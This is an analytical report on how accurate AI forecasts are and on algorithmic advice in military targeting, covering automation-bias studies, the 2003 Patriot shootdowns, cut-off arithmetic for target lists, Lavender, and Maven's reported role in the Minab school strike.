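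### How accurate AI forecasts are now

GPT-4-Turbo is a poor guide to what an adviser could use today. By late 2026, the best AI systems were forecasting ordinary world events about as accurately as the best human forecasters.

ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

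The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus put their lead at 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) put it at 0.26 points that summer. Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. Four of the professionals still beat every individual AI system. The result also depends heavily on which AI systems are on the team, since a team of all 274 lost by 12 points.

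Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result because the superforecasters last made predictions for it in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is fair, and the institute lists the same caveat. The objection doesn't apply to Metaculus, where the professionals and the AI systems competed in the same season.

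Most of these top systems are specialised systems that search for news and combine several models. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind them.

### Why a crisis is harder to forecast

Some ForecastBench questions include the current prediction market price, which already reflects the views of many informed people. Dominus (2026) calculated that none of the 527 human or AI forecasters tested had reliably beaten the price they were given. There was no market where informed traders bet on who was living in the Abbottabad compound, and a government in a secret crisis would also lack such a price.

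Rare events also make it easy to get a good Brier score. If attacks occur in 1% of cases, software that always displays 1% never gives a warning, yet it scores about 0.01, far better than the superforecasters' 0.081.

The bigger difference is that an adversary can choose what the forecaster sees, as spoofers do in markets. Forecasters in a typical tournament predict things like next month's inflation figure, which nobody is hiding from them. Suppose 10% of a certain kind of crisis end in an attack, and that satellites detect troop movements before 80% of attacks and in 10% of the crises that end peacefully. If they detect none, the chance of attack falls to 2.4%. If attackers learn to move at night, so that satellites detect movements before only 30% of attacks, the correct figure is 8%, but the software still displays 2.4%. A government that thinks being caught unprepared is 19 times as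 bad as a needless alert should raise the alert when the chance of attack is above 5%, but would stand down if it followed the software.

Past crises are of little use in testing for this because a language model's training data usually includes how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites evidence that telling a model to ignore this knowledge doesn't work. It also cites a study in which models changed their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when new evidence arrived, which would be a serious fault in a live readout. These findings may not hold for the newest systems. Wargames against a team that knows what information the software receives would be a fairer test.

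Leaders in a crisis also need conditional forecasts. Obama had to ask how Pakistan would react if he ordered the raid, and a government that fears an attack has to ask whether raising its alert would deter the other side or provoke it. Alexander lists conditional forecasts first among the abilities that researchers still have to test in AI. Such forecasts are hard to score because once a government has raised its alert, nobody can observe what the adversary would have done otherwise.

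## Algorithmic advice in military target identification

Militaries use software to identify targets faster, usually with a person in place to catch its mistakes. An air defence crew may have a minute to decide whether an approaching aircraft is friendly, and an army at war may have to judge thousands of targets in a few weeks. By comparison, President Obama's advisers studied one compound for months before the Abbottabad raid. The software described here gave people labels, scores or recommendations, but no public account shows that it gave them calibrated probabilities.

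### Friend or enemy?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people use algorithmic advice when identifying military aircraft. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used features such as wing and tail shape to decide whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's.

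After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds, each giving them 7 or 10 seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described each adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in training, and decided at random whether its advice was right.

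Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured switching, the share of rounds in which people changed their answer after seeing advice. It averaged 23%. They treat frequent switching to an AI's answer as a sign of automation bias, and infrequent switching as a sign of algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an algorithm in favour of one's own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is better.

Switching is a poor measure of either, because changing a wrong answer to a right one is an improvement. The advice in this experiment was right about half the time, which is no better than chance when there are two possible answers, but participants had no way to know that. They had averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in the practice rounds, hardly better than guessing, so they had good reason to follow an adviser that had supposedly passed extensive tests.

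### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI from 0 to 1. The score combined their answers to two quiz questions with how much they had heard about AI and whether they had written code or used AI products. The table shows the predicted chance of switching after AI advice.

| Type of background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
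| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined score | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The researchers explain this pattern with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their account, people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, beginners are impressed by it but don't yet recognise its limits, and people with more experience know when to check it.

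The evidence that switching rises with the combined score is stronger than the evidence that it later falls. The 16% switching rate is what the published coefficients imply at a combined score of 1, but nobody in the sample scored above about 0.9, where the coefficients imply about 19%. The best-informed people therefore switched about as often as the least informed.

People with more background in AI may still have switched more wisely. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This supports the theory more strongly than the switching rates do, because it accounts for whether the advice was right.

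### West Point cadets

For *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

This time the researchers took into account whether the advice was correct. They defined automation bias as switching to an AI's answer when it was wrong, and algorithm aversion as not following the AI's answer when it was right. They counted only the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough for people to check the advice themselves.

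| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Correct in practice rounds | 52% | 77% |
| Automation bias, share of all AI-advised rounds | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Predicted chance of switching when the AI was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Algorithm aversion, share of all AI-advised rounds | 45.1% | 44.4% |

Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex, so the cadets' greater skill at the task does not seem to explain it. Cadets probably also had more correct initial answers, which gave them more chances to switch to a wrong one.

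The algorithm aversion figures probably include many people who already agreed with the AI. Kahn and colleagues write that they looked at advice that contradicted the first answer. But 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, with AI advice in about four-ninths of them. That makes about 524 rounds with advice, and the analysis contains 516, so it seems to include nearly all of them, whether or not the advice contradicted the cadet. The AI would have been right in about 258 of the 516, and the researchers count 229 as aversion. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in most of the 229 they had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change. The experiment therefore can't show whether cadets reject good advice as often as civilians do.

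Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had passed extensive testing (8.5% of rounds, against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, although the advisers described as tested were no more accurate than the others.

The researchers suggest that West Point's training may explain the cadets' results, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were all from one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and answered in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Comparing cadets randomly assigned to take an AI course earlier or later would be a better test of the training. Background in AI did not significantly predict automation bias in this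 smaller sample, but the researchers tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a peak in bias among cadets with a moderate background.

### What a survey task leaves out

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and nobody was in danger. An air defence crew, by contrast, may be near the end of a night shift and may die if it mistakes a missile for a friendly aircraft. Fear could make people follow a warning they would otherwise question. The laboratory experiments on time pressure had mixed results even without that fear.

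Rank also matters, because a junior soldier may have orders to follow the system unless there is clear evidence against it, whereas a survey participant can ignore the AI without explaining the decision to a superior. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with the organisation, not the operator's psychology.

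The experiments also tested only how people responded to advice they received, so they could not show whether people overlook a target when the software raises no alert.

The aircraft in the pictures were partly hidden, but no enemy had tried to disguise them. In war, armies use camouflage, decoys and false signals. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) said automatic targeting would catch fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. A realistic test would let an opposing team study the classifier first and then choose what the participants see.

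### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery near the Kuwaiti border fired at a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of the plane's flight path and the lack of a friendly identification signal. The inquiry thought the signal had probably failed. The software's criteria were broad because they covered missiles from all over the world rather than only those Iraq was likely to have.

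The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on spotting false alarms. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew had more difficulty getting outside information. According to the inquiry, if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

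In the second accident, the software mistook the F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot had engaged nine ballistic missiles. With so many friendly flights, even very rare errors can cause a disaster. If the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside nine correct warnings, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong.

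The task force found that the system was too automatic and recommended giving operators more control. Horowitz and Kahn also attribute the accidents to both human and machine failures, made worse by the practice of leaving the system on its automatic settings. But more control helps only if operators know something the software doesn't, such as which aircraft are due back and by what route. The operators who shot down the Tornado had little such information, so attributing their decision to automation bias would blame them too much.

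Overruling the machine can be just as deadly. In 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

### How a cut-off turns scores into a list

An air defence system classifies one track at a time. Software can also score a whole population and list everyone above a cut-off. Suppose that 2,000 people in a population of 100,000 are legitimate targets, and that the software correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 98,000. The list then contains 1,800 correct names and 4,900 wrong ones.

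Only 27% of the people on the list are targets, even though the test is 18 times as likely to flag a target as a non-target (a likelihood ratio of 18). The table compares this cut-off with two others, using invented error rates.

| Cut-off | Targets caught | Others flagged | Correct names | Wrong names | Share of list correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 60% | 0.5% | 1,200 | 490 | 71% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
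| Low | 97% | 15% | 1,940 | 14,700 | 12% |

Lowering the cut-off from high to middle adds 600 correct targets and 4,410 other people, so only 12% of the new names are correct. A commander who wants a longer target list can get one this way without any new intelligence. The list also doesn't show who scored very high and who scored just above the cut-off.

A threshold message helped the loan specialists described earlier, but for them both kinds of mistake were equally bad. In target identification the harms differ, because one mistake may kill a civilian and the other may leave a fighter free. An army therefore has to weigh those harms when it chooses the cut-off, and it needs to know how often people near the cut-off are really targets.

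Checking each name could remove many errors, but it takes time. One person would need about 37 hours to review the middle list's 6,700 names at 20 seconds each, and more than 1,100 hours at ten minutes each.

### Lavender

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported that Israel had used software called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. Their account relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. It said Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects.

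According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the person was a man. This check removes some errors but gives little evidence of whether a particular man is a fighter. If half of the 4,900 wrong names in the example were women's and all the real targets were men, the check would raise the share of correct names from 27% to 42%.

The magazine also reported that the army had checked a sample and found Lavender about 90% accurate. If that means 90% of the names were correct, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people marked by mistake. If it means the software flags 90% of militants, the number of mistakes could be much larger, as the cut-off example shows.

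The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

In a footnote based on a *Washington Post* investigation, Kahn and colleagues also write that the account of reviews lasting only seconds was probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. Their explanation would shift attention from hurried reviewers to the people who set the cut-off, but it would not show that the cut-off was right. To settle the dispute, outsiders would need records of the scores, the time spent on each name and how often analysts rejected one.

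People's actions can also make a score like this less accurate. *+972* reported that Lavender sometimes flagged people who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A militant who knew this could lower his own score and raise someone else's by giving away his old phone.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the American company Palantir, combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff choose targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting operation in the 2003 Iraq war that needed more than 2,000 people. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026.

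Pentagon data published in 2024 suggest that Maven was worse than people at recognising objects. Livingstone reports that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, and fewer than 30% in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system may have improved since. These figures also measure object recognition in images, which is a different task from checking whether a building is still used for the purpose listed in a database.

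### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the attack to the United States and counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

Most accounts of the deadly strike on a school in Iran begin with an outdated record. Just Security writes that a preliminary American inquiry traced the error to old target information from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that the school had once been part of a military site, but satellite images showed that it had since gained new walls and a separate entrance.

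People apparently had chances to catch the mistake. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected. Three sources told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Those warnings were built into the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If that account is right, heeding the software's warnings might have prevented the strike.

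Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes's summary, military records still listed the school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and Maven included it among its recommended targets. People involved in the internal review said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Bloomberg also reported that specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, but it did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

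Semafor's account is compatible with Bloomberg's, although Semafor's headline blames humans instead of AI. Software can pass on an outdated record, and people can fail to check it because the recommendation looks reliable. That failure to check would be automation bias, a human failure even when a machine's output contributes to it.

These accounts contain no report of anyone seeing a probability or score for the school, so the strike is not evidence about probability readouts. But outdated records could have made a readout wrong too. Suppose 98% of target records are correct when new and 3% of sites change use each year. After ten years without an update, only about 72% of the records would still be correct, but software that didn't account for their age would still display 98%.

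Sources also disagree about the role of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which the military used alongside Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps identify places of interest. Channel 4 News' *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said Claude did not draw up target lists.

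American officials have said little publicly about the Iran school strike. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military was still investigating and never targets civilians, while Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had a role (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to delay publication until after the November elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had neither published the findings nor announced a release date, according to EconoTimes.

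To show whether staff relied too much on Maven, the findings would have to include what it displayed about the school, whether it gave the age of the record, and how long people spent checking this information. A conclusion that "a human made the final decision" would not answer those questions.
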